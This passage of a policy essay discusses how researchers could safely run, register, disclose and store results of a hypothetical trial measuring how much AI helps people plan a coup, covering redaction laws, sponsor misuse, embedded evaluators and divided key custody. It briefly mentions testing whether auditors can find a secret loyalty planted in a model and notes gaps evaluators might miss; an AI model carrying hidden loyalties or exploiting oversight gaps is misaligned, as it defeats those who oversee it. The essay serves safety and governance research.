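Researchers can't report a flaw in a constitution to a vendor, as they could with a flaw in software. Suppose the plans show that a president can extend a state of emergency indefinitely because no vote is required. The justice ministry might be best placed to draft an amendment, but it answers to the president, and a court usually can't act until someone brings a case. The researchers could tell the members of a parliamentary committee on the constitution, provided that they tell every party on it at the same time. If only the governing party knew, it could exploit the gap instead of closing it.

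A weakness in a chain of command is more delicate to disclose, because foreign governments would want to know about it and the officer who could fix it fastest may also be the one who could exploit it. The researchers should therefore tell someone outside the chain as well as someone in it. In Germany, the outsider could be the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, who helps the Bundestag oversee them. Elsewhere, the best choice might be a defence committee or the ministry's senior lawyers.

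Telling more people about a weakness makes it more likely that someone will fix it, but also that someone will leak it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 20% chance of acting on a warning and a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If the researchers tell three people, the chance that at least one acts is 49% and the chance of a leak is 6%. If they tell ten, the chances are 89% and 18%. Real recipients talk to each other, so these figures are only a guide, but telling only one trusted official is probably rarely the best choice.

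The deadline needs to be longer too. Congress took almost two years to clarify the law on counting electoral votes, even though the problem was well known. But without a deadline, a government could ignore a warning indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to wait a year and then publish the weakness and a proposed remedy, so that voters can press for the repair. The publication would not describe how a plotter could exploit the weakness.

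Researchers should find out whom to contact before they have anything to report. OpenAI found in 2019 that it was unclear, even among AI developers, whom to approach about another organisation's unreleased models.

### What uplift researchers disclose now

Of the 16 human uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts in the summer of 2025, nine were published, four were under review and three were not expected to be published. This is a fairly good record, but it may overstate how much the field publishes, because only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, although the researchers repeatedly tried to reach more.

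Readers also may not be able to understand a published result. One expert complained that the reports companies issue with their models often leave out what the participants did: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Readers may not even know whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise, and an uplift ratio of 2 means something quite different in each case.

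Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful uplift. Only one, OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats, has public data. The developers did not give the number of participants for four of the evaluations. For four, including one of those, they reported finding no significant effect but gave no figures for it. Two of the studies without figures had only eight or ten people in each group, so they could easily have missed a large effect. Companies could have published the averages and sample sizes without helping anyone build a weapon.

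PowerBench, the benchmark of requests for power, shows how much researchers can disclose when they design a study with disclosure in mind. Martorell and colleagues plan to release all their requests, the settings for every model, the judge's instructions, its verdict on each answer, and their analysis code. They will withhold the nearly half a million answers, except for the 60 that people labelled to check the judge. The files will carry a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers notice if the benchmark is in a model's training data.

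They argue that the requests are safe to publish because they name no method and exclude explicitly illegal means. They concede that someone could use the results to choose the nationality or language most likely to get help, but judge the benefit greater because developers cannot correct a bias they have not measured. Their ethics statement gives no separate reason for withholding the answers, though the obvious reason is that the answers contain whatever help the models gave.

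Withholding the models' responses does little harm, because anyone who doubts the verdicts can send the same requests to the same models while they remain available. To repeat a human trial, doubters would have to recruit new participants, as one of Paskov's experts pointed out. If a coup trial withholds its plans, outsiders therefore need another way to check the scores.

Experts also gave Paskov and colleagues possible solutions. One was an advisory board that includes people from the relevant field and judges what is too dangerous to publish. Another was to write different reports for different readers, so that a regulator sees more than the public. One expert mentioned contracts that guarantee the right to publish, though a researcher who depends on a company for access to its model may be unable to insist on one.

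### What the law lets companies leave out

California and New York now require the largest AI developers to publish some safety information. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

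The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without undermining that protection, and keep the full version for at least five years. Researchers who publish a redacted coup study could reasonably describe their redactions in the same way, since readers learn much more from "we removed the scoring criteria because they would help someone rank plans" than from a blank page. They should be more cautious about adopting the five-year minimum, because the files could leak for as long as they are stored.

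New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its grounds for redaction and its five-year rule are much the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Some information goes only to the state. In California, large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.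 New York will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Neither law seems likely to make a company disclose a coup study. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by doing one of a few listed things. The list includes expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and escaping human control. Helping someone plan a coup is not on the list. An AI system that killed protesters on its own might count, but both states exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so people could dispute whether the order was lawful. A company that measured a large uplift in coup planning could probably keep the result to itself without breaking either law. Theft of the plans would not be a reportable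 incident in California either.

### Registering a study in confidence

A sponsor that is allowed to withhold results can choose which ones to announce. Scientists usually guard against this by preregistration, which means publishing a study's hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. Others can then see if the researchers change the question to fit the answer. But preregistering the invented trial openly would mean publishing its rubric.

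Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry where researchers would file their full study plans. Only approved people could read the plans, and independent experts would review the methods before the study began. They also want the institutes to keep confidential registries of results, which would let someone compare findings across companies.

The registry would hold the invented trial's scenario, rubric, rules for dropouts and planned statistical analysis. With the rubric on file, the researchers could not raise the uplift ratio by removing the points for completeness after seeing the scores.

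The public should also see a short entry with the sponsor's name, the general subject and the date when results are due, so that outsiders can notice if a study started but never reported. The entry could include a cryptographic hash of the confidential plan, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. An auditor with access to the plan could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it, but a plotter could learn nothing useful from the hash alone.

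A hash of the plan cannot show that the plan was good, and a registry full of coup rubrics would be a target for theft. It is also unclear who should keep unpublished results, since a government institute may be the wrong host for studies of how governments seize power.

### A result of no uplift

Suppose the web-search teams in the invented trial average 30 points and the AI teams average 32. With 20 teams in each half and a standard deviation of 15, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 10 points, so AI might have made the plans slightly worse or improved them by a third. These results would not justify the sponsor announcing that AI does not help people plan coups.

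The equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would let the researchers claim no meaningful uplift only if the whole interval lay within a limit they had set beforehand. With a limit of 5 points, this trial would fail. To have an 80% chance of passing, even if AI truly made no difference, they would need about 310 teams, which means having 930 people plan a takeover. A small trial can therefore rarely justify a claim of no meaningful uplift.

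The researchers should still publish the result, with the averages, the interval, the hours allowed and the exact version of the model. A plotter learns very little from it. Legislators would overestimate the risk if researchers published only large effects, and underestimate it if companies published only reassuring ones. The report should also state that the result will become outdated.

### A large uplift on a model already in use

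Now suppose the AI teams average 90 points, a ratio of 3, and the model is already publicly available. The trial used a version without refusals, so the researchers should first check how much the ordinary version helps. They can do this quickly by giving the assignment to the model alone.

If the ordinary version of the model also helps and runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone. The researchers should report the problem privately to the developer, wait about 90 days, and then publish the ratio and the model's name.

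If people can download the model, nobody can recall it. Delaying publication therefore achieves less, because a capable plotter could run his own test at any time. Still, an opportunist may not have thought of testing models, and naming this one would save him the search. But publishing nothing would leave legislators unaware of a danger that no patch will remove.

The researchers could first warn governments, opposition parties and other developers, then publish the ratio and describe the model only by type, for example as a downloadable model released before a certain date. Outsiders could not repeat the test from that description, so the researchers should give the name in confidence to evaluators at other institutions. If many downloadable models perform about equally well, hiding the name protects nobody and the researchers may as well publish it.

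### A result that implicates a serving government

The invented trial uses a fictional country, but its plans might resemble current events. Suppose most of the high-scoring plans begin with the same four steps, and a real president has recently taken three of them. If the researchers warned his government, he would learn what they had noticed, and the government might classify the study or threaten the university's funding.

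Staying silent would favour the president, but publishing the comparison could amount to a false accusation. Governments replace officials and declare emergencies for many reasons, and a resemblance to a students' plan is weak evidence of intent. The researchers should ask independent constitutional lawyers to judge, from the public record alone, whether the steps are lawful. If the lawyers find a serious problem, they can publish their legal argument under their own names, without the plans. Readers can check that argument, and it will be more persuasive than the trial.

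The timing will look political whatever the researchers do, especially before an election. They can reduce this by registering the publication date before they have any results. If they keep to it, nobody can fairly accuse them of timing publication to suit the results.

### What the invented trial should release

The researchers can now decide about each item.

| Item | The public gets | Selected readers get | What happens afterwards |
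|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and ratios | Every total score, the ratios and their intervals | The same | Stay public |
| Methods | Hours, model version, tools, recruitment, dropouts and how participants felt | The same | Stay public |
| Description of the fictional country | The full text, if outside readers agree that it resembles no real country | The full text | Stays public |
| Rubric | Broad headings, the points for completeness, and how far the experts agreed | The full rubric, on an offline computer | Researchers keep it only if they will repeat the trial |
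| Plans by the teams and the model | Nothing | A random sample, for a second panel to score | Researchers destroy them after the check |
| Chat transcripts | How often people asked for each general kind of help | A sample, for the same panel | Researchers destroy them with the plans |
| Prompts and software | A general description | The model's developer and approved evaluators | Researchers keep them offline for one repeat, then delete them |
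| Failure analyses | The weakness and a remedy, after the notice period | People who can repair the weakness | Researchers delete the details once someone has made the repair |
| List linking names to plans | Nothing | Nobody outside the team | Researchers destroy it after the last interview |

The total scores are safe to publish, and anyone could use them to recalculate the uplift ratio. It is not safe to publish each team's points on each criterion, because they would show which obstacles most of the plans failed to overcome.

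The second panel takes the place of public access to the plans. Its members, not the researchers, should draw ten of the 40 plans at random and score them without seeing the first scores. They would then publish a short statement on how closely their scores matched the first ones. Ten plans are too few to confirm the ratio precisely, but enough to expose careless or biased scoring. Participants should know about this panel before they consent.

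The rubric is the hardest item to decide on. Researchers need it to compare next year's model with this year's on the same scale, but it may stay useful for decades to someone plotting a power grab. They should therefore keep it only if they have a funded plan to repeat the trial. Otherwise, they should destroy it once the second panel has finished.

The researchers should publish the scores and methods within six months of the last session, whatever the results. The only exception is the 90 days' notice to a developer, which can run during those six months. The researchers need this commitment in their contract with the sponsor before they recruit anyone. If the sponsor refuses, the researchers should not run the trial, because they would be creating 40 takeover plans with no assurance that anyone who could prevent a takeover would learn the results.

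## Who should run the experiments and hold the results

A sponsor could publish everything it had promised and still keep a copy of the takeover plans. It might have a use for them, whereas a health ministry has little to gain from releasing a deadly virus it has studied. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the likeliest plotters, and they also control the unrestricted models, secure buildings and much of the money that a realistic trial would need.

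### Adding the sponsor to the calculation

The earlier break-even example considered a 2% chance that the plans leak. The study was worthwhile as long as a leak would raise the risk of a power grab by less than 25%. Now add a 10% chance that the sponsor itself uses the material, and suppose for simplicity that this does the same damage as a leak. The study still cuts the risk by 0.5% on average, so the break-even point is

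h = 0.5% / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 4%

A trial that looked fairly safe now does more harm than good if misuse would raise the risk by even 5%.

The 10% is invented, and nobody could measure the true figure, since a sponsor with bad intentions would be unlikely to admit them. It may be much too high for an ordinary research agency. But a sponsor can misuse the results without staging a coup. A minister who reads that most of the plans failed because of one independent payroll office could quietly put an ally in charge of the payroll office in his own government.

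| Assumption | Break-even increase in risk from misuse |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of a leak, and a trustworthy sponsor | 25% |
| 2% chance of a leak, and a 10% chance that the sponsor misuses the plans | 4% |
| The same, but with no chance of a leak | 5% |
| The same as the 4% case, but a sponsor who misuses the plans also blocks the safeguard | Just under 4% |
| The same as the 4% case, but four in five such sponsors could have got equally good plans anyway | About 13% |

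Perfect security against theft would therefore raise the break-even point only from about 4% to 5%, so on these numbers the choice of sponsor matters far more than security.

The best argument for accepting a powerful sponsor is that it doesn't need the trial to do harm. If most sponsors who would misuse the trial's plans could have made their own with an unrestricted model, the trial is responsible for only a small part of the damage. The argument is weaker for the rubric, which is harder to recreate.

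The assumption that a leak and misuse by the sponsor would do equal damage probably favours the sponsor, because a defence ministry has troops and most strangers who find a leaked plan do not. If misuse by the sponsor did three times as much damage as a leak, the study would break even only if a leak raised the risk by less than about 1.6%.

### Project Camelot

Governments have sponsored politically sensitive social science before. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a study of why revolts break out in developing countries and what governments could do to prevent them. The Special Operations Research Office at American University ran the project, which was expected to cost up to $6 million, a huge sum for social science at the time. The planners hoped to build a model to help the army predict and influence political change. The work was unclassified, and the researchers were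 free to publish it.

In 1965 an anthropologist, Hugo Nutini, described the project to scholars in Chile without telling them that the army was paying for it. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was working in Santiago, had been invited to take part and knew who the sponsor was. He refused and told his Chilean colleagues about the army's role. Newspapers and legislators in Chile denounced the project as American interference, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, cancelled it in July, before the main fieldwork began. President Johnson then ordered the State Department to review government-sponsored research that might affect foreign relations.

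Camelot is good evidence that a sponsor's identity can ruin a study whatever its methods are. It also caused problems for American researchers in Latin America who had nothing to do with the army. But the project was cancelled too early to show whether the army would have misused the findings. There is no good evidence that Camelot contributed to Chile's military coup eight years later.

Galtung could expose the project because it was unclassified. According to the historian Joy Rohde's *Armed with Expertise* (2013), campus protests after the scandal helped push military social research towards private contractors, where the public saw less of it. Something similar could happen if universities banned coup-planning trials while governments and companies remained free to run them.

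### The Hoffman report

A sponsor can also influence the people who write the ethical rules. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that psychologists could ethically assist with national security interrogations. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. After years of criticism, the APA hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His 2015 report found that APA officials had colluded with officials at the Defense Department to keep the association's guidelines no stricter than the department's own. He concluded that their main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists.

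Hoffman found that the APA officials had avoided learning more when they had reason to suspect that interrogations were abusive, but he did not find that they knew about the abusive programme. The APA barred psychologists from national security interrogations a few weeks after his report. Several people the report criticises dispute its findings, and some sued for defamation.

The case shows that a sponsor may get a favourable ruling without paying for it if the people making the ruling hope for a good relationship with the sponsor. Members of a specialist committee for coup studies should therefore disclose past and expected work for likely sponsors. The case concerned professional guidelines, so it is little evidence of how a sponsor would treat experimental results, and it doesn't show that military money corrupts everyone who accepts it. Hoffman could read the association's internal emails,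 which outside critics had mostly been unable to see. A future investigator would need similar access, so the researchers should keep their correspondence with the sponsor even if they destroy the plans.

### What developers and governments test for

Some AI companies already forbid their models to assist with a power grab. Anthropic's constitution, for example, prohibits Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. But no one can learn from such a rule how much the model would help a plotter who had removed its refusals.

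The companies' published safety frameworks mostly cover threats other than power grabs. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation, which is more relevant because a plotter may need to change many people's minds. Neither sets a threshold for help with planning a coup. The companies may have tested for this privately, but their published frameworks do not require it.

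Proposals for new laws have similar gaps. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could hasten those risks. A power grab could involve several of these, but a model might pass every test and still give excellent advice to someone plotting one.

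Government institutes have concentrated on similar risks. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American and British AI safety institutes examined a model's biological, cyber and software capabilities in their first joint test, published in November 2024. The US government renamed its institute in 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British institute has also studied persuasion. Neither institute seems to have published a test of how much AI would help someone plan a coup.

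Companies and institutes could reasonably start with tests that leave no takeover plans behind. They could check whether an AI agent obeys an unlawful order, or whether auditors can find a secret loyalty that researchers planted in a small model.

### AI developers

A developer could run the invented trial more easily than anyone else. It has the strongest models and can remove their refusals. It can also read its records of customer use, where it might notice people already asking for this kind of help. If the trial revealed a flaw in the public version, the developer could change that version within days.

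An obvious objection to a developer holding the results is that its chief executive could read them. Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", especially to prevent unauthorised access to models without guardrails, but a security team that works for those executives would find this hard to provide. A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer finding no uplift, since a large effect might delay a product or alarm a government customer.

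Employees might warn outsiders about misuse, but only if they feel able to. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of them said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. Employees with that fear would be unlikely to report a coup study run in secret.

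A developer that doesn't sponsor a trial may still end up with the transcripts if participants use a model on its servers, because everything they type is sent there. The researchers could avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own hardware, though it might be weaker than the best private ones. Alternatively, the developer could install its model on an isolated computer at the university, and both sides could agree on how to delete the model afterwards.

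### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leading developers began to promise outsiders much more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

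The two companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. The companies also discussed having staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

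Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may criticise these publicly without revealing what was removed. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access have narrower tasks and need its approval to publish.

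OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce has a six-week project on alignment tests. None of the four will check in general whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

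Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Some nonprofits plan to use their own funding, which removes one conflict of interest, but the company still decides which evaluators get access.

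Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers to demand documents and order changes, while evaluators see only what a contract allows. Even legal powers may not be enough, since a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that its supervisory staff often deferred too much to the banks.

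These evaluators would help detect a secret loyalty, because some of them can examine training data and processes. They are less likely to discover a secret coup study. A chief executive could give the project to a few trusted people and keep it off the systems that evaluators use. METR's access to Anthropic also excludes customer data, so if a government used Claude to plan something improper, the evaluators probably wouldn't see the conversations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings in which evaluators ran it.

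### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page voluntary agreement has four layers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls.

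The US AI accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats and asks companies to prevent their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. Companies therefore have no clear duty under the accord to study power grabs, and they choose who checks their work.

The board committee could still be useful because the board can dismiss the chief executive, who can overrule an internal safety team. A company could let its outside auditor report signs of secret loyalty directly to that committee. This would not help if the chief executive controls the board.

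The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by early December the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Until such a law passes, a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when the public would most need it.

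### Governments

A government can offer secure facilities, staff with security clearances, and its own experience of hostile planning exercises. It could compel a developer by law to provide a model. It also has a duty to defend the constitution, and only the state can repair many of the weaknesses that a trial might reveal.

The danger is that the head of state or the armed forces could be the first to read about those weaknesses. This is a reason for caution under any government, even if its present leaders would never misuse the results, because later leaders could inherit the files.

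The government could also classify the findings. Under a 2009 executive order, US officials may classify information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A university that accepted a defence contract for the invented trial might therefore lose the power to publish results that it could have published with private money. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal crimes or prevent embarrassment, but officials in the same executive branch would usually make the first decision about whether to classify the findings.

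*From Democracies to Autocracies* gives another reason to worry about the security services as a sponsor. It traces six AI systems used in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and finds that centralised systems run by executive authorities often escaped formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions. The systems were mostly for surveillance and policing, so the finding may not hold for a research project, but the same institutions would probably run one.

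The Super Intelligence Force, the new US body for coordinating AI policy, would be a poor choice to run coup simulations or hold their results. Trump announced it on 4 October. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the director of national intelligence heads it, its other leaders include a senior official from the Department of War, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. That structure may be sensible for coordinating policy, but it would give the president the results of research on how a president could take power illegitimately.

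A government can also pressure a developer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War retaliated. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. A developer that held the results of a coup study might struggle to keep them from a government that was also an important customer.

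Different parts of a government have different interests, and a legislature could sponsor the research itself. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose board was split equally between the two parties and between the House and Senate. It would have suited this kind of study fairly well, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995, so even a well-designed body may not last. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. This would help no matter who ran the trial, because legislators need someone who can explain the results.

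### Universities and independent institutes

University researchers are usually further from political and military power, and they have professional reasons to publish. Most universities also have an ethics committee, which would give participants at least some protection. An independent institute can be similarly distant from power, and it may more easily hire people who know how to run AI models securely.

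Outside organisations can still depend on governments or AI companies. RAND, which has already run a planning study on biological attacks, gets much of its funding from the US government. Small evaluation organisations depend on AI companies for access to models, and a company that disliked a finding could choose a different evaluator next time. A simulated coup experiment therefore needs a written guarantee of model access until the results are published. A downloadable model would be a useful fallback.

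A university also needs protection from the state. In 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands. A federal judge later ruled the freeze unlawful, but another university might have given in before a court could decide. Money from several private funders would make a coup study less vulnerable to this pressure, although the government could still threaten the university's other grants.

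Security is probably the weakest point. An ordinary department is a bad place to store 40 takeover plans, since students and visitors come and go and a determined intelligence service could get in. But on the numbers above, a university with a 6% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of misusing the plans would have a break-even point of about 7%, compared with about 5% for a perfectly secure sponsor with a 10% chance of misuse. A somewhat less secure university could therefore be the safer choice, provided the difference in trustworthiness is this large.

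A university or an independent institute seems, for now, the best body to run the invented trial. It should use another organization's secure computers if its own are inadequate, and it should not hold all the sensitive files alone.

### Dividing custody

The researchers could encrypt the plans and give three institutions a share of the key, so that any two could open the files together but none could do so alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each institution receives a different point on the line. Any two institutions can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone can't, because lines through a single point could cross the axis at any height. The real method uses a finite set of numbers, so that a single share leaves every possible key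 equally likely.

Suppose each of three institutions independently has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the plans. If each had a complete copy, the chance that at least one would misuse them would be 27%. If any two had to cooperate, the chance would fall to 2.8%, and with a 2% chance of a leak, the break-even point would rise from 4% to about 10%. Requiring all three would reduce the chance of misuse to 0.1%, but one lost key or one stubborn institution could then permanently prevent a legitimate check.

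The benefit depends on the institutions being independent. If the same president appoints the heads of two of them and both would obey him, the chance of misuse goes back to 10%, as if there were only one key. Institutions that depend on different people for their money and appointments would be a better choice, even if each is slightly less secure.

A legislature's audit office could hold one share, since it has experience with secret documents and answers to more than one party. A university that did not run the trial could hold another. The third could go to an institution abroad, which a domestic leader would find harder to pressure. The joint test by the American and British institutes is a partial precedent for working with foreign partners, but both institutes belong to the executive branches of their governments, and they were testing a company's product. A government may be much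 less willing to share a list of weaknesses in its own constitution, with good reason, since foreign powers have supported coups. A foreign university is therefore a safer partner than a foreign ministry.

Courts are better suited to settling disputes than to storing files. If a parliamentary committee wanted to read a plan and the researchers refused, a judge could inspect it privately and decide how much the committee needed to see. The custody agreement should give both sides the right to take such a dispute to court.

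| Body | What it contributes | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | A model on an isolated computer | The plans, transcripts or full rubric |
| Ministries and armed forces | Repairs to weaknesses they learn about | The plans, the full rubric or participants' names |
| University team | The trial and the published report | The power to reopen the files alone |
| Legislature's audit office | One share of the key | A second share, or control over another keyholder |
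| Another domestic university | One share of the key, and some members of the second scoring panel | Funding from the trial's sponsor |
| University abroad | One share of the key | Participants' names |
| Courts | Decisions about disputed access | Files, except when a case requires them |

This arrangement would protect the plans for only a few months if the researchers destroy them after the second panel has checked the scores, as proposed earlier. It would protect the rubric for longer if the researchers keep it to test later models. Participants and scorers would still remember what they had read, despite the encryption and divided keys. The keys also no longer protect the files once they are open, so the second panel should read them on one offline computer, with someone from each of two institutions present.

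Dividing custody can also leave nobody responsible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that fragmented AI systems spread accountability among so many organisations that it became hard to hold any of them to account. The same could happen if a share of the key went missing and each institution assumed another was dealing with it. One named person, with no access to the files, should record each time the files are opened and report it to the legislature.

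### Where democratic checks are already weak

All this assumes that at least two institutions can refuse an improper request, which isn't true in some countries. After the Law and Justice party won Poland's 2015 election, it filled the Constitutional Tribunal with judges of its choice. An agreement that relied on the tribunal to resist the government would have lost much of its value within about a year, even though the court kept its name and formal powers.

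Custody agreements should therefore have an expiry date. The institutions holding the files could be required to renew the agreement every year, after an outsider checks who now appoints and pays their leaders. If they did not renew it, they would delete the files. Deletion is a safer default than publication because it keeps the plans from a new government without giving them to everyone else. The check should be simple enough that a captured institution can't dispute it for months.

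In a country where the courts, legislature and universities already answer to one leader, nobody could safely hold detailed plans. Moving the study abroad would solve only part of the problem. An institution can survive in exile, as Central European University did when it moved most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna after Hungary changed its law on foreign universities. But participants may have relatives at home, and a government could use a foreign study of its weaknesses as an excuse to arrest critics who had never heard of it. Project Camelot provoked a strong reaction even in Chile, which was then a democracy.

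Researchers could do useful work for people in such a country without writing takeover plans. They could test whether widely used models help draft unlawful orders in the local language, using fictional officials and deleting the answers. Lawyers could analyse the emergency powers in the published constitution. The Venice Commission, which advises members of the Council of Europe and other countries on constitutional law, already publishes opinions of this kind. The government may ignore these opinions, but opposition parties, journalists and judges can read them without having to trust whoever holds a secret file.
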